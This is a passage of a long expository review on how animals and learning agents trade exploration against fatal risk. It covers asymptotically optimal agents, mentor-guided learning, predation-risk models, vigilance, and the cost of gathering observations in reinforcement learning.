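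One remedy is to make exploration stop. *Evolution of behavioral flexibility and the forming and breaking of habits* (Leimar, Dall and colleagues, 2026) models foragers that choose among eight food sources and begin with high estimates of all of them. Exploring distracts them from predators and triples the predation hazard. At these hazards, a forager would have an 85 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 trials if it always fed by habit, 83 per cent if it explored for only 50 trials in each of two environments, and 62 per cent if it explored throughout.

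Leimar and colleagues let the foragers' learning rules evolve. The evolved foragers explored when conditions changed, then settled on one food source and stopped learning. This substantially reduced deaths from predation without drastically reducing food intake, provided each environment lasted long enough.

### An agent that has to try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that an agent will end up destroyed or incapacitated if it keeps exploring enough to guarantee eventual success in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. These include environments with traps, without resets, or with rules that change over time.

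The guarantee is asymptotic optimality, which *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) defines in two versions. The strong version requires the gap between the agent's expected reward and the best it could achieve from its present position to shrink to zero. The weak version requires only the average gap over time to shrink to zero. Both are modest requirements, since even the agent in Hell meets them.

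The theorem also assumes that the true environment has no "Heaven", meaning no course of action that leads to nearly maximal reward for ever. Under its assumptions, for any event, an agent with the strong guarantee will, with probability 1, either make the event happen or lose access to it. Losing access means that no recognisable situation keeps recurring in which the agent could bring about the event with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is either destroyed or no longer able to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the latter incapacitation because a real-world agent with no access to any means of destroying itself has lost much of its ordinary ability. The weak guarantee gives a slightly weaker result, in which opportunities for destruction may continue but become rare.

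The proof works by contradiction.

1. Suppose a situation keeps recurring, and the agent tries some plan in it only a finite number of times, say ten.
2. Imagine a second world that is identical to the true one until the eleventh try, which leads to maximal reward for ever.
3. The agent never makes the eleventh try, so its experience is the same in both worlds and it behaves the same way in both.
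4. In the second world it passes up Heaven again and again, so it is not asymptotically optimal there. But the guarantee covers every computable world, including that one.
5. The agent must therefore try every computable plan infinitely often in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

If one of those plans has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent each time it is tried, the agent's chance of surviving N separate tries is at most (1 − ε)ᴺ, which approaches zero as N grows. If ε is 0.1 per cent, this upper limit is about 37 per cent for 1,000 tries and less than 0.01 per cent for 10,000.

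As a child, one of the three researchers wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out. He thought it unlikely that he could fly and never tested it, but it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful.

The known asymptotically optimal agents are in danger even if Heaven exists. One of them is Inq, the agent in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019). Inq is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more, but its exploration rule does not make it explore less when exploring might be fatal.

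No working program fully meets the theorem's conditions, because *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* also proved that no computable agent can have either guarantee over all computable environments. But the same arithmetic applies to simpler rules that keep returning to every action, such as UCB1, whose bonus for a neglected action keeps growing. If an action has a fixed chance of destroying the agent at each try, an agent following UCB1 will repeat the action until it destroys the agent.

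### Ways out of the theorem

Designers can avoid the theorem's conclusion by ruling out some worlds in advance. The simulated Mars rover, for example, assumes that safety varies smoothly over the ground, so it doesn't have to consider that stepping off a cliff might bring a large reward.

They can also give up the guarantee and let the agent stop exploring when the expected benefit is too small, as an agent in a Bayes-adaptive process does. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5, and the other gives nothing until some unknown time and 1 from then on. The agent starts out believing there is a 50 per cent chance that this time will never come. Trying the uncertain action at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, its belief that the time will never come rises to about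 99 per cent. Another try would sacrifice a tenth of its value for about a 1 per cent chance of success, so it stops. It may miss the higher reward if that begins at step 101, but Cohen and colleagues consider stopping reasonable when exploration can be fatal.

Cohen and colleagues' solution is an agent called Mentee, which leaves all exploring to a mentor. Mentee asks for help more often the more it expects to learn from the mentor's next actions, whereas Plaut and colleagues' agent asks in unfamiliar situations. Cohen and colleagues proved that the probability of Mentee asking shrinks to zero and that it eventually does at least as well as the mentor.

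The experiment placed Mentee in a simulated 10-by-10 grid with walls, rewards and traps that imposed a permanent penalty. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee asked for help in about 7 per cent of steps. The proof doesn't guarantee Mentee's safety when it acts on its own, because Mentee could still enter a fatal state by generalising badly from what it has seen.

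### Learning under protection

Many young animals explore while their parents limit the harm from mistakes. Cohen and colleagues compare this to human childhood, in which parents try to ensure that a child may break an arm but not a neck. Protection lowers z during the trial, and an animal that learns early has longer to use what it learns. But it may learn habits that suit only the protected environment.

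*Optimizing play for learning risky behaviour* (Rajendra and Gokhale, 2026) models this problem with a predator that learns by trial and error which prey to attack. The predator aims to reach an energy reserve of 100 units, the level at which it can reproduce. Safe prey never escape but provide little energy. Dangerous prey provide a lot, but a failed attack injures the predator, which then loses energy and needs time to recover. Protection reduces the energy lost to injury during the juvenile phase and changes nothing else.

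The benefit of protecting juveniles depends on whether the best behaviour is similar in the juvenile and adult phases. When dangerous prey are common and usually caught, even a highly protected juvenile becomes a nearly optimal adult, because failed attacks are rare and the harm they cause has little effect on the best choice. Under many other conditions, adults that had a long protected phase perform worse than those that grew up with the full danger, and more protection widens the gap. Protection can still help if the juvenile phase is short. When it lasts a tenth of the time needed to learn the adult task, protected juveniles often do better as adults than unprotected ones.

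Rajendra and Gokhale therefore recommend gradual exposure when the two environments differ substantially. Meerkats do something similar for their pups. Adult helpers first bring them dead scorpions, then live ones, and finally ones that can still sting.

The model measures how quickly a predator learns, but not whether it survives while learning. When a simulated predator starves or dies of an injury, it starts again with new reserves and keeps everything it has learned. Because death ends a real juvenile's learning, the model probably understates the benefit of protection.

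### Learners with one life

Most reinforcement-learning experiments let agents start again. In *Prospective Learning in Retrospect*, Bai, Shuai and colleagues (2025) instead gave a simulated forager a single life with no resets. The forager moved along a track of seven cells with two food patches three steps apart. Food alternated between the patches every ten steps and declined after each switch. The best strategy was to leave before the food ran out and reach the other patch just as its supply began.

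A "prospective" agent, trained to reduce its future losses as well as its present ones, performed significantly better than a standard learning agent. When it also received the time as an input, it came close to the best possible performance because it could anticipate the next switch.

These results are preliminary, and the task tests anticipation more than caution. Nothing on the track could kill the forager, so it lost only some food when it made a mistake, and the regular switches gave it many chances to correct its timing.

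## How prey estimate a danger they seldom observe

A forager can learn from sampling a poor patch because it loses only a meal, but it can't learn from being killed by a hawk. Every living animal therefore has a record free of fatal attacks, whether it lives in a safe place or has been lucky in a dangerous one. It has to judge danger from near misses, indirect signs and the hours in which nothing happened.

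Those hours are weak evidence. Suppose a bird thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a hawk hunts in a clearing, and that a hawk there would attack in any given hour with probability 0.1. After one hour without an attack, Bayes' rule gives

P(hawk | no attack) = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7) = 0.28

The bird needs 20 quiet hours to bring its estimate down to 5 per cent. If a hawk does hunt there, the chance of at least one attack in that time is 88 per cent.

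### How long to hide

An animal in a burrow has even less information, because it often cannot tell whether the predator outside has left. The ecologist Andrew Sih analysed this problem in 1992 and found that uncertain prey should often stay in their refuge long after the predator has gone.

A small example shows why. Suppose half of the predators still waiting leave in each hour, so the chance that one remains after t hours is 0.5ᵗ. An hour outside yields 1 unit of food, and a predator that is still there kills the animal with probability 0.4. If the animal's life is worth 100 units of food, it should come out when

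0.4 × 0.5ᵗ × 100 < 1

which takes 5.3 hours. Half of the predators leave within the first hour, so the animal typically spends more than four hours hiding from nothing. A hungrier animal, whose life is worth only 25 units of food, should come out after 3.3 hours.

The example assumes that when the predator leaves doesn't depend on how long the prey hides. Rhoades and Blumstein (2007) describe a "waiting game" in which the prey tries to outwait a predator that may remain nearby. If predators stay for as long as prey usually hide, hiding longer gives less protection than the example suggests, and the prey still loses the feeding time.

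### The price of a false alarm

The same imbalance between a lost meal and a lost life affects the decision to flee. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, argues that we should expect frequent false alarms from a well-designed defence when an animal loses little by responding, loses a great deal by missing a real danger, and cannot be sure whether the danger is real.

Zylberberg and DeWeese (2011), in *How should prey animals respond to uncertain threats?*, worked out where the threshold for fleeing should lie. In their main example, the animal reduces everything it senses about an object to one score. Predators score higher on average than harmless objects, but both sets of scores vary, with a standard deviation of 1. If the two averages are D apart, the animal should flee from any score above

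midpoint + ln(K)/D

Here K is the number of harmless objects times the harm from a needless flight, divided by the number of predators times the harm from missing one.

Suppose an animal meets ten harmless objects for each predator, and missing a predator does 100 times as much harm as fleeing needlessly. K is then 0.1. The animal should flee from 96 per cent of harmless objects if D is 1, but from only 8 per cent if D is 4. In both cases it misses fewer than 1 per cent of predators. Better information (a higher D) removes most of the false alarms and makes the relative harm of the two errors matter less. An animal that could recognise predators with certainty would flee only from them, however much harm fleeing did.

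This animal can know that only one object in eleven is a predator and still flee from nearly every object, so its fleeing doesn't show that it believes danger is common.

### The dispute over overestimating danger

For most of the 1990s, ecologists argued about a separate question, whether prey should overestimate danger. Amos Bouskila and Daniel Blumstein started the dispute in 1992 with a model of a forager that plans using a wrong estimate of the danger in one of two patches. Koops and Abrahams rebuilt the model in *Life history and the fitness consequences of imperfect information* (1998).

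The forager burns 1 unit of energy in each of 25 steps. It starts with 13 units and must finish with more than 3. The safe patch offers a 15 per cent chance of finding 1 unit per step, with almost no danger. The risky patch offers an 80 per cent chance of finding 2 units, with a 4 per cent chance of death. The forager cannot meet its needs in the safe patch alone, so it must spend about a third of its time in the risky one.

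Bouskila and Blumstein looked for the zone of tolerable error, the range of risk estimates that lower a forager's fitness by less than 0.1 per cent. For a true risk of 4 per cent, the zone ran from 2.4 per cent (40 per cent too low) to 9.8 per cent (145 per cent too high). They concluded that if estimating danger accurately itself reduces fitness, animals should use simple rules of thumb that overestimate it.

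Peter Abrams objected in *Should prey overestimate the risk of predation* (1994) that overestimating or underestimating the risk can be better, depending on whether feeding too much or too little does more harm. Suppose an animal that feeds for e hours starves with probability exp(−e) and adds 0.1 to its risk of being eaten with each hour. The two risks add up to 33.0 per cent at the best value of e. An animal that estimates the hourly risk at 0.05 feeds for too long, which raises the total to 35.0 per cent. One that estimates it at 0.15 feeds too little, which raises the total to 34.0 per cent. The underestimate adds about twice as much risk as the equally large overestimate.

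This result depends on the shape of the starvation curve, which here bends most sharply when the animal feeds little. If it bent most sharply when the animal fed a lot, the overestimate would be the more harmful error. Under Abrams's condition, animals should usually overestimate danger when the curve's third derivative is negative, as in this example, and underestimate it when the third derivative is positive.

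Bouskila, Blumstein and Marc Mangel replied in 1995 that Abrams's model left out chance and so could not be compared with theirs. They added that Bouskila had tried other relations between food and fitness and still found that overestimation was favoured. Abrams answered that none of those relations met his conditions for underestimation. Koops and Abrahams tested this by running the original model with several relations between the forager's final reserves and its fitness.

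| Effect of final reserves on fitness | Tolerable estimates of a true 4 per cent risk |
|---|---|
| All or nothing at a threshold | 2.4 to 9.8 per cent |
| Rises in a straight line to a maximum | 1.6 to 5.4 per cent |
| Rises quickly, then more slowly | 3.2 to 4.4 per cent |
| Rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off | 3.2 to 6.8 per cent |

Bouskila and Blumstein had used the all-or-nothing relation, which suits an animal that only has to survive until the breeding season. Food beyond the threshold adds nothing to its fitness, so excessive caution does no harm until the animal starves. When every extra unit of food adds to the animal's offspring, excessive caution lowers fitness immediately. Small details can reverse the bias too. With the third relation in the table, changing the level of reserves at which fitness peaks made the zone lean towards overestimation.

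Overestimating danger is therefore not always best for prey. *Ecological uncertainty and antipredator behaviour* (2023) still presents overestimation as the usual result of uncertainty, because a missed threat can be fatal while a false alarm only wastes time and energy. But it also notes that the opportunities lost to false alarms add up, and in Koops and Abrahams's model, the value of those opportunities determines which error is worse.

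### Signs of danger and signs of safety

An animal can improve its estimate of danger by attending to cues, but it cannot attend to all of them. *Safety Cues Can Give Prey More Valuable Information Than Danger Cues* (Luttbeg, Ferrari and colleagues, 2020) models prey that must divide their attention between danger cues and safety cues. A danger cue, such as the sight of a hawk, is precise when risk is high, but an empty sky may only mean that the hawk is well hidden. A safety cue is precise when risk is low. For example, birds may sing more as danger falls and go silent at moderate risk, so prey can use the song to distinguish between low levels of risk but learn little from silence about how high the risk is.

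The modelled animal lives for up to 20 steps. In each it chooses a foraging effort ε between 0 and 1, finds an item of food with probability ε, and dies with probability

μ = κ · r · ε^τ

Here r is the current level of risk, from 0 to 1, and κ sets how deadly the predators are. The exponent τ sets how danger grows with effort: evenly if τ is 1, and at an increasing rate if τ is larger. At the end, a surviving animal has as many offspring as the number of items it has found, x. The best effort comes from working backwards:

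F(x, t, r) = max over ε of (1 − μ) · E[F(x′, t + 1, r′)]

where x′ is x + 1 if the animal finds food and x if it doesn't. The risk level r′ is usually the same as before, but in each step it has a fixed chance of jumping to a new random value.

The animal never observes r directly, so it receives one cue per step and uses it to update its estimate of r by Bayes' rule. In the main comparison, the random error in a danger cue has a variance of 0.05 when r is 0.9 and 0.37 when r is 0.1. For a safety cue, these values are reversed.

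In general, prey that attended only to safety cues had the most offspring. The last step of the animal's life shows why. Suppose κ is 0.75, τ is 1 and the animal has already found 7 items. It should then choose ε to maximise

(1 − 0.75rε)(7 + ε)

An animal should forage at full effort if r is below about 0.15 and hide if r is above about 0.19. Learning that r is 0.9 rather than 0.6 is useless because the animal should hide in either case, but learning that r is 0.1 rather than 0.3 brings it out to feed. Luttbeg and colleagues found that halfway through the full model, prey should hide at any r above 0.4, so a danger cue is most precise where behaviour hardly varies.

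An animal with no food by the last step has nothing to protect, so it should forage at full effort until r reaches 0.67 and then ease off. Precise information about high risk therefore does help it. Luttbeg and colleagues found the same exception for animals with little food late in life, and they expect danger cues to be more valuable when starvation is likely. The advantage of safety cues also shrank greatly when prey turned each food item into offspring immediately, because they had no accumulated food to lose by dying.

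In the model, prey average the efforts that would be best at each possible level of risk. This average can differ from the best effort for an animal that doesn't know the level, so some of the disadvantage of a vague cue may come from how the prey use it.

Several experiments suggest that real animals respond to signs of safety. Luttbeg and colleagues cite one in which crabs ate fewer clams when they heard predatory fish than in silence, and more when they heard snapping shrimp. In another, house finches resumed feeding sooner if they could see other birds eating. But few researchers have measured how the precision of a cue changes with risk, so it is uncertain whether these cues fit the model's definition. Since the shrimp sounds increased feeding, researchers who use harmless animal sounds as a neutral control for a predator's call may be comparing danger with safety.

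### When more predators mean less fleeing

Zylberberg and DeWeese's threshold assumes a fixed loss from fleeing, but an animal that flees now is hungrier at the next alarm. *Predicting behavioural responses to novel organisms* presents state-dependent detection theory, which makes the threshold for action depend on the animal's energy reserves. In *The erroneous signals of detection theory*, Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues showed that with this kind of feedback, prey can become less responsive to an ambiguous cue when predators become more common, the reverse of a standard prediction.

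Suppose an animal makes ten feeding visits a day and needs four meals. Where predators are rare, it hears a rustle on two visits. It can flee both times and still eat eight meals. Where predators are common, it hears a rustle on eight visits. If it fled every time, it would eat only two meals and starve, so it must ignore at least two rustles, even though each is more likely to come from a predator.

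Experiments often find that prey exposed to danger become more fearful of unfamiliar smells. In *Background predation risk induces anxiety-like behaviour and predator neophobia in zebrafish*, researchers exposed some fish to alarm cues, the chemicals that injured fish release, and others to plain water. They then tested the fish with either water or the odour of an unfamiliar predator. Fish from the dangerous background reacted much more fearfully to the odour than to water, while fish from the safe background showed no significant fear of either.

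Neophobia, the fear of novelty, works like a high hazard prior, a belief that unknown things are dangerous before any experience of them. According to *Embryonic background risk promotes the survival of tadpoles facing surface predators*, neophobia probably helps because many species do not recognise particular predators from birth, and an animal must survive its first encounter to learn from it. When danger is rare, the lost feeding may outweigh this benefit. *A neuro‐behavioural model of neophobia* reports that captive fish exposed to predator cues early in life later survived better in the wild.

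The two effects of danger are compatible. A dangerous background makes an unknown smell more likely to mean a predator, and it also makes fish lose more feeding time if they react to every smell. An experiment too short to make the fish hungry would show only the first effect.

A prior based on past dangers can fail against new ones. In *Prey Responses to Exotic Predators*, Ehlman, Trimmer and Sih (2019) modelled prey that meet an exotic predator. Prey responded poorly if the predator did not resemble those they knew. A history with many native predators could improve their response, but under some conditions it made the response worse. Prey that had evolved where danger was easy to recognise could also be more vulnerable to an exotic predator.

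### Caution that outlasts the danger

Fear can persist after a threat has gone, and *The propensity for re-triggered predation fear in a prey fish* notes that renewed exposure can restore weakened fear. *Using computer games to explore foraging-predation trade-offs and spatial learning in humans* tested whether people also stay cautious when they know the danger is over.

In the study, 33 people guided a figure from a cave to two fruit trees and carried food back, with a cash prize for the top scorer. Each person played two five-minute levels, one with predators and one without, and knew the order in advance. A predator chased any player who came within 350 pixels, unless the player hid in a bush. A player who was caught lost a point and had to stand still for two seconds. To test willingness to explore, the researchers also added barriers around the first tree each player found, so that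 repeat visits took longer.

Players hid more when there were predators, whichever level they played first. Visits to the trees fell more when predators appeared than they rose when predators left. The researchers interpret this difference as caution carried over from the dangerous level. Predators did not significantly change how soon players moved on to the second tree.

Fatigue could produce the same difference in visits. If danger reduced each player's visits by 3.5 and fatigue reduced them by 1.6 in the second level, players who began in safety would make 5.1 fewer visits in the second level than in the first, and those who began in danger would make 1.9 more, which matches the results. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot clearly separate the two explanations.

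The time players took to reach their first tree also gives little evidence that caution lasts. According to the reported estimates, players who had just faced predators were about as fast in the safe level as those who had not. Earlier safety did make people react more strongly to danger on this measure, since players who began in safety took about 16 seconds longer once there were predators.

### Why false alarms survive

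The players had to enter the second level, so they could discover that it was safe. An animal that can stay away may self-censor, avoiding something so thoroughly that it never gathers the evidence that the thing is harmless.

The organisation theorists Jerker Denrell and James March described a general version in 2001. They called it the hot-stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. Learners repeat choices that went well and drop those that went badly. Suppose a new food is as good as a familiar one on average, but varies more. A learner whose first taste is unusually good eats it again and discovers its true average, while one whose first taste is unusually bad stops eating it and continues to underestimate it. Over time, learners as a group come to undervalue new and variable options.

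Even a perfect learner can fall into this trap. *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience* (Meacham and Bergstrom, 2016) models a fox that comes across a series of burrows. Each burrow holds either a rabbit, worth 1 to the fox, or a badger, which injures the fox and is worth −1. Badgers occupy a quarter of the burrows in a good environment and three quarters in a bad one. The fox starts out believing that the two environments are equally likely, has a 5 per cent chance of dying of other causes at each step, and learns nothing from a burrow it leaves alone.

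Meacham and Bergstrom calculated the best possible rule for the fox. After one badger, it believes there is a 75 per cent chance that the country is bad, but it should still dig again because a good result would be useful for the rest of its life. Once it has met two more badgers than rabbits, its belief reaches 90 per cent and it should give up for good. In good country, the chance of ever reaching that point is

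(0.25/0.75)² = 1/9

or about 11 per cent. This matches their result that after 20 burrows, 11.1 per cent of foxes in good country wrongly thought it was bad. Only 0.2 per cent of foxes in bad country thought it was good, because a hopeful fox keeps digging and soon meets more badgers.

A rule that made foxes more optimistic would help some of the unlucky ones, but it would do worse on average because foxes in bad country would also dig more. The fox's caution is therefore the best policy in advance, even though it turns out to be a mistake for about one fox in nine. Badgers never kill foxes in this model. If they did, many overconfident foxes would die before they could correct their beliefs, and an even larger share of the survivors would be pessimists.

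In a second version, the fox can listen at the burrow before it digs, and badgers are easier to hear in good country. A fox that decides not to dig still learns a little from what it hears, so no fox is stuck for ever. After 20 burrows, 8.8 per cent of foxes in good country were wrongly pessimistic and 4.5 per cent of those in bad country were wrongly optimistic. This version also changes the payoffs, so the smaller gap cannot be attributed to listening alone.

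Ball and Gunaydin (2022), in *Measuring maladaptive avoidance*, describe a similar pattern in anxiety disorders, where avoidance keeps patients from confronting their false beliefs about threats. Meacham and Bergstrom point out that their model predicts the success of exposure therapy, in which patients face what they fear and so get the evidence they were missing.

### What a pessimistic harm estimate needs

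A learning agent limits its own evidence in the same way when it bars every action whose pessimistic estimate of harm exceeds a limit, as happened to action B after four tries. More trials are a poor remedy when the possible harm is fatal. After n tries without harm, an agent can be 95 per cent confident only that the chance of harm is below about 3/n. To show at that confidence that a risk is below 1 in 1,000, it needs about 3,000 harmless tries. If the true risk is exactly 1 in 1,000, it has a 5 per cent chance of completing them all without harm.

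The agent therefore needs a hazard prior, and both its level and its strength matter. Suppose two agents start by putting the risk of an action at 10 per cent, one as firmly as if it had seen 1 harm in 10 tries and the other as if it had seen 10 in 100. The first agent's estimate falls to 1 per cent after 90 harmless tries and the second's after 900, so a designer who sets the strength of the prior also sets how fast caution relaxes. A prior from a simulator has the weakness that Ehlman and colleagues found in prey, since it may give no warning of a hazard unlike any in the simulation.

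The right amount of pessimism also depends on the agent's task. An agent that only has to meet a quota, like the forager with an all-or-nothing threshold, can overestimate danger considerably and lose little. The same error does more harm to an agent rewarded for every extra unit of work.

An agent that has barred an action needs a way to become less cautious about it without trying it. One option is to let old evidence fade, as Luttbeg and colleagues' prey do because the danger may have changed. With a 20 per cent chance of change per step, an animal that was sure r was 0.9 should expect it to be about 0.63 after five steps. The estimate then approaches the long-run average of 0.5 but never falls below it. An animal halfway through its life would still hide at an estimate of 0.5, so it needs evidence of safety to come out.

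A record of harm cannot distinguish a safe hour from a dangerous one in which nothing happened, because it shows zero for both. The simulated Mars rover avoids this problem by measuring how safe the ground is, even where nothing has gone wrong, and using each measurement to judge nearby cells. Designers of other agents could look for signals that vary at low levels of risk, such as whether other machines are working normally in the same area. Such a signal is useful only if it stops when danger rises, as birdsong does when a hawk comes near. If the other machines cannot detect the danger either, they will keep working, and the agent will treat a dangerous place as safe.

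## Watching, pausing and inspecting as ways to buy information about danger

A forager can hear birdsong while it feeds, but it notices many other signs of danger only if it stops to look. Vigilance is time or attention taken from feeding to look for danger. An animal can also pause before entering a dangerous place, or approach a predator to find out what the predator is doing. Each of these takes time, reduces feeding or adds risk, so it is worthwhile only if the protection it gives outweighs the loss.

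### How much time to spend watching

In 1999, Brown, Laundre and Gurung, in *The Ecology of Fear*, published a model of vigilance with mule deer and mountain lions in mind. A deer spends a share u of its time watching, and its predation hazard is

μ = m/(k + bu)

Here m is the rate at which it encounters predators, 1/k is how deadly they are to a deer that never watches, and b is how effectively watching reduces the danger. Let f be the deer's feeding rate when it isn't watching, and r the value of a unit of food in offspring. The deer should then choose the u that maximises

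rf(1 − u) − m/(k + bu)

A little more watching loses food worth rf and lowers the hazard by mb/(k + bu)². At the best u, the two are equal:

rf = mb/(k + bu)²

Solving for u gives

u = √(m/(brf)) − k/b

The deer should never watch if the result is below 0 and should always watch if it is above 1. The table uses m = 0.1, k = 1 and rf = 0.04.

| Effectiveness of watching, b | Best share of time watching, u | Hazard at that u |
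|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.063 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.032 |
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.014 |

When b is 0.4 or less, watching does not reduce the danger enough to make up for the lost food. The best share of time to spend watching peaks at about 0.63, when b is 1.6. It falls at higher values of b because a few glances can remove most of the danger. A deer that seldom looks up may therefore be either very good at spotting lions or unable to escape from them. Seeing a lion protects the deer only if it can escape, so b depends on the deer's speed and distance from cover as well as its eyesight.

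The formula also implies that a deer should watch less when food is worth more. Brown and colleagues wrote that vigilance rises with r, but their equation for the prey's growth implies the opposite.

A deer that knows when a predator is near can feed much more and still face less danger. Suppose b is 4 and a lion is nearby 10 per cent of the time, with m at 1 when it is there and 0 when it isn't. A deer that cannot tell whether the lion is near must watch 54 per cent of the time, which leaves 46 per cent for feeding, and its average hazard is 0.032. A deer that always knows can watch only while the lion is near, so it feeds 90 per cent of the time and its average hazard is 0.020.

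Animals in groups can share the watching. Ronald Pulliam modelled this in 1973 with birds that raise their heads at random moments. If a bird looks up once every ten seconds on average and a hawk is visible for five seconds before it strikes, a lone bird misses the hawk 61 per cent of the time. A flock of ten misses it less than 1 per cent of the time. If each of the ten looked up a fifth as often, the flock would still miss only 37 per cent of hawks. These figures depend on the birds looking up independently and on one bird's alarm alerting all the others.

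### Stopping between cover and food

An animal that seems to stop and check for danger on its way from cover to food can benefit from stopping even if it learns nothing, as Rands (2017) showed in *Leaving safety to visit a feeding site*. In the model, food is 80 steps from cover, and a predator may appear whenever the animal is outside. When one appears, the animal runs for cover, and the predator has a chance to kill it at every step. If that chance is 0.1 per cent per step, the predator kills about 8 per cent of animals that flee from the food, but only 2 per cent of those that flee from 20 steps out.

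Rands used dynamic programming to find the best behaviour under 50,000 sets of conditions. In 29 per cent of them, the animal travelled between refuge and food without stopping and waited under cover between meals. This was most common where predators appeared often. In the other 71 per cent, it tended to approach the food slowly, moving in about 26 to 32 per cent of time steps on average, and to retreat at full speed. It often turned back towards the food before reaching the refuge. Waiting partway kept it close to the food and shortened its run to safety.

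The animal in this model always knows whether a predator is present, so it learns nothing by pausing. The same may be true of real animals that hesitate, including mice that pause near a robotic predator. To show that an animal is gathering information, researchers need evidence that what it sees during the pause affects what it does next. Field evidence on pausing is limited. Rands cites an anecdotal report of several bird species that flew between cover and food without stopping.

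### Swimming towards a predator

Some fish leave their shoal and swim towards a predator, a behaviour known as predator inspection. According to *Guppies in large groups cooperate more frequently in an experimental test* (2023), inspection can give fish information that helps them escape, and it may deter the predator. If there is no threat, the fish can return to feeding sooner. The guppies in the study inspected more often in larger groups, even though one inspector can inform the whole group and each fish might therefore be expected to leave inspection to others.

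In 1992, Lee Dugatkin measured the danger of inspecting predators by sorting guppies according to how readily they inspected one, then putting them in a tank with a smallmouth bass. After 60 hours, 40 per cent of the most reluctant inspectors were still alive, compared with 15 per cent of the intermediate fish and none of the keenest. The keen inspectors may also have been bolder in other ways, so inspection itself may not account for the whole difference. The fish also could not leave the tank, which limited how they could use what they learned. In the wild, guppies from places with many predators tend to inspect more, which suggests that the information can be worth the danger there.

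Fish may also differ in how much inspection they need. *Brain size affects the behavioural response to predators in female guppies* (2015) compared females from lines bred for large and small brains. The fish inspected in 82 per cent of trials with a model predator and 17 per cent of trials with a harmless object. Large-brained females spent much less time inspecting than small-brained females. They may have learned what they needed faster, like the deer with b at 20, but the time difference alone cannot confirm this.

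### Checking before eating

In *Risk-Aware Decision Policies for Agents Under Noisy Perception*, Szczecina (2026) used a simulation to test whether foragers should check an object before they approach it. Each run lasted up to 750 steps and began with 50 agents, 150 items of food and 20 motionless predators, placed at random in a square 100 units wide. An agent died if it touched a predator or ran out of energy.

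The agents inferred whether an object was food or a predator from two noisy signals: a label, "food" or "predator", which was wrong with probability ε, and a second signal that tended to be higher for food. The agents combined the two by Bayes' rule, starting from a 50 per cent chance that the object was food. Szczecina compared three fixed policies.

- A blind agent approached if food was the more likely answer and moved away if it wasn't.
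- A sceptical agent approached or moved away only if it was at least 65 per cent confident. Otherwise it took a step in a random direction.
- A verifying agent that was less than 65 per cent confident stood still and spent energy to get a clearer reading. It then followed the sceptical rule.

Szczecina ran each policy at each noise level with 20 random seeds, each giving a different starting layout. When at most 10 per cent of labels were wrong, agents under all three policies survived for about 700 steps. The blind agents' average fell to about 650 steps when 20 per cent of labels were wrong and to 200 when half were. Survival fell more gradually under the other two policies, and the verifying agents lived longest.

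In a harsher version, predators were 1.5 times as likely to be mislabelled, so at the highest noise level three quarters of them looked like food. The sceptical agents then did about as badly as the blind ones, while the verifying agents still survived longest and ate the most. With this much noise, agents needed better information as well as doubt.

Starvation caused a larger share of the verifying agents' deaths, and this share rose with noise. Szczecina attributes this to the time and energy they spent checking. But agents could die only from starvation or predation, so any policy that prevents predation raises starvation's share, even if no more agents starve. The verifying agents' greater food intake suggests that checking helped them feed overall.

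Szczecina set all three policies by hand, and the agents did not learn. The simulation therefore shows that checking can work, but not that a learning agent would discover it. Checking was also unusually safe because the predators never moved. An agent that stood still to look was in no danger from them, unlike a guppy that inspects a bass.

### When a look is worth its price

Most reinforcement-learning agents never have to decide whether to look, because the standard formulation, as *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations* (2025) explains, assumes that they observe the new state after every action. In *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization* (2020), the agent instead chooses at each step both what to do and whether to measure the result, with a penalty for each measurement. If it doesn't measure, it relies on its own estimate of the state.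 Its goal is to maximise reward minus the penalties.

Planning for every possible future uncertainty takes a lot of computation. Krale, Simão and Jansen (2023), in *Act-Then-Measure*, simplified the problem by having the agent ignore future uncertainty about the state when it chooses an action. The agent then estimates the "measuring value" to decide whether to measure. They proved a limit on how much performance this shortcut can lose.

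Suppose an agent gains 1 by crossing a safe room, loses 10 by crossing a room with a hazard, and gets 0 by staying out. If the probability of a hazard is p, crossing without looking has an expected value of 1 − 11p. A look that always reveals the hazard lets the agent cross only when the room is clear, which has an expected value of 1 − p before subtracting any penalty for looking.

| Probability of a hazard | Best result without looking | Result after looking | Value of looking |
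|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 9 per cent | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 50 per cent | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90 per cent | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Looking is most valuable when p is about 9 per cent, where the agent is almost indifferent between crossing and staying out. The agent is most uncertain when p is 50 per cent, but looking is less valuable there because the agent would stay out anyway and a look is less likely to change that decision. If looking reduces the agent's payoff by 0.2, the agent should look whenever p is between 2 and 80 per cent.

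Under Szczecina's 65 per cent rule, the agent looks only when p is between 35 and 65 per cent. At 20 per cent, it would be confident enough to cross without looking and would lose 1.2 on average, whereas looking first would gain it a net 0.6. The confidence an agent needs before it acts should therefore depend on how much harm a mistake would do.

Measuring can have harmful effects that appear only later. In *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied an app that encourages people to exercise and can survey them about their commitment to being active. The answers help determine when the app sends a reminder, but frequent surveys may make people lose interest. The model doesn't penalize measuring directly, and the agent instead has to learn how measurements affect later states.

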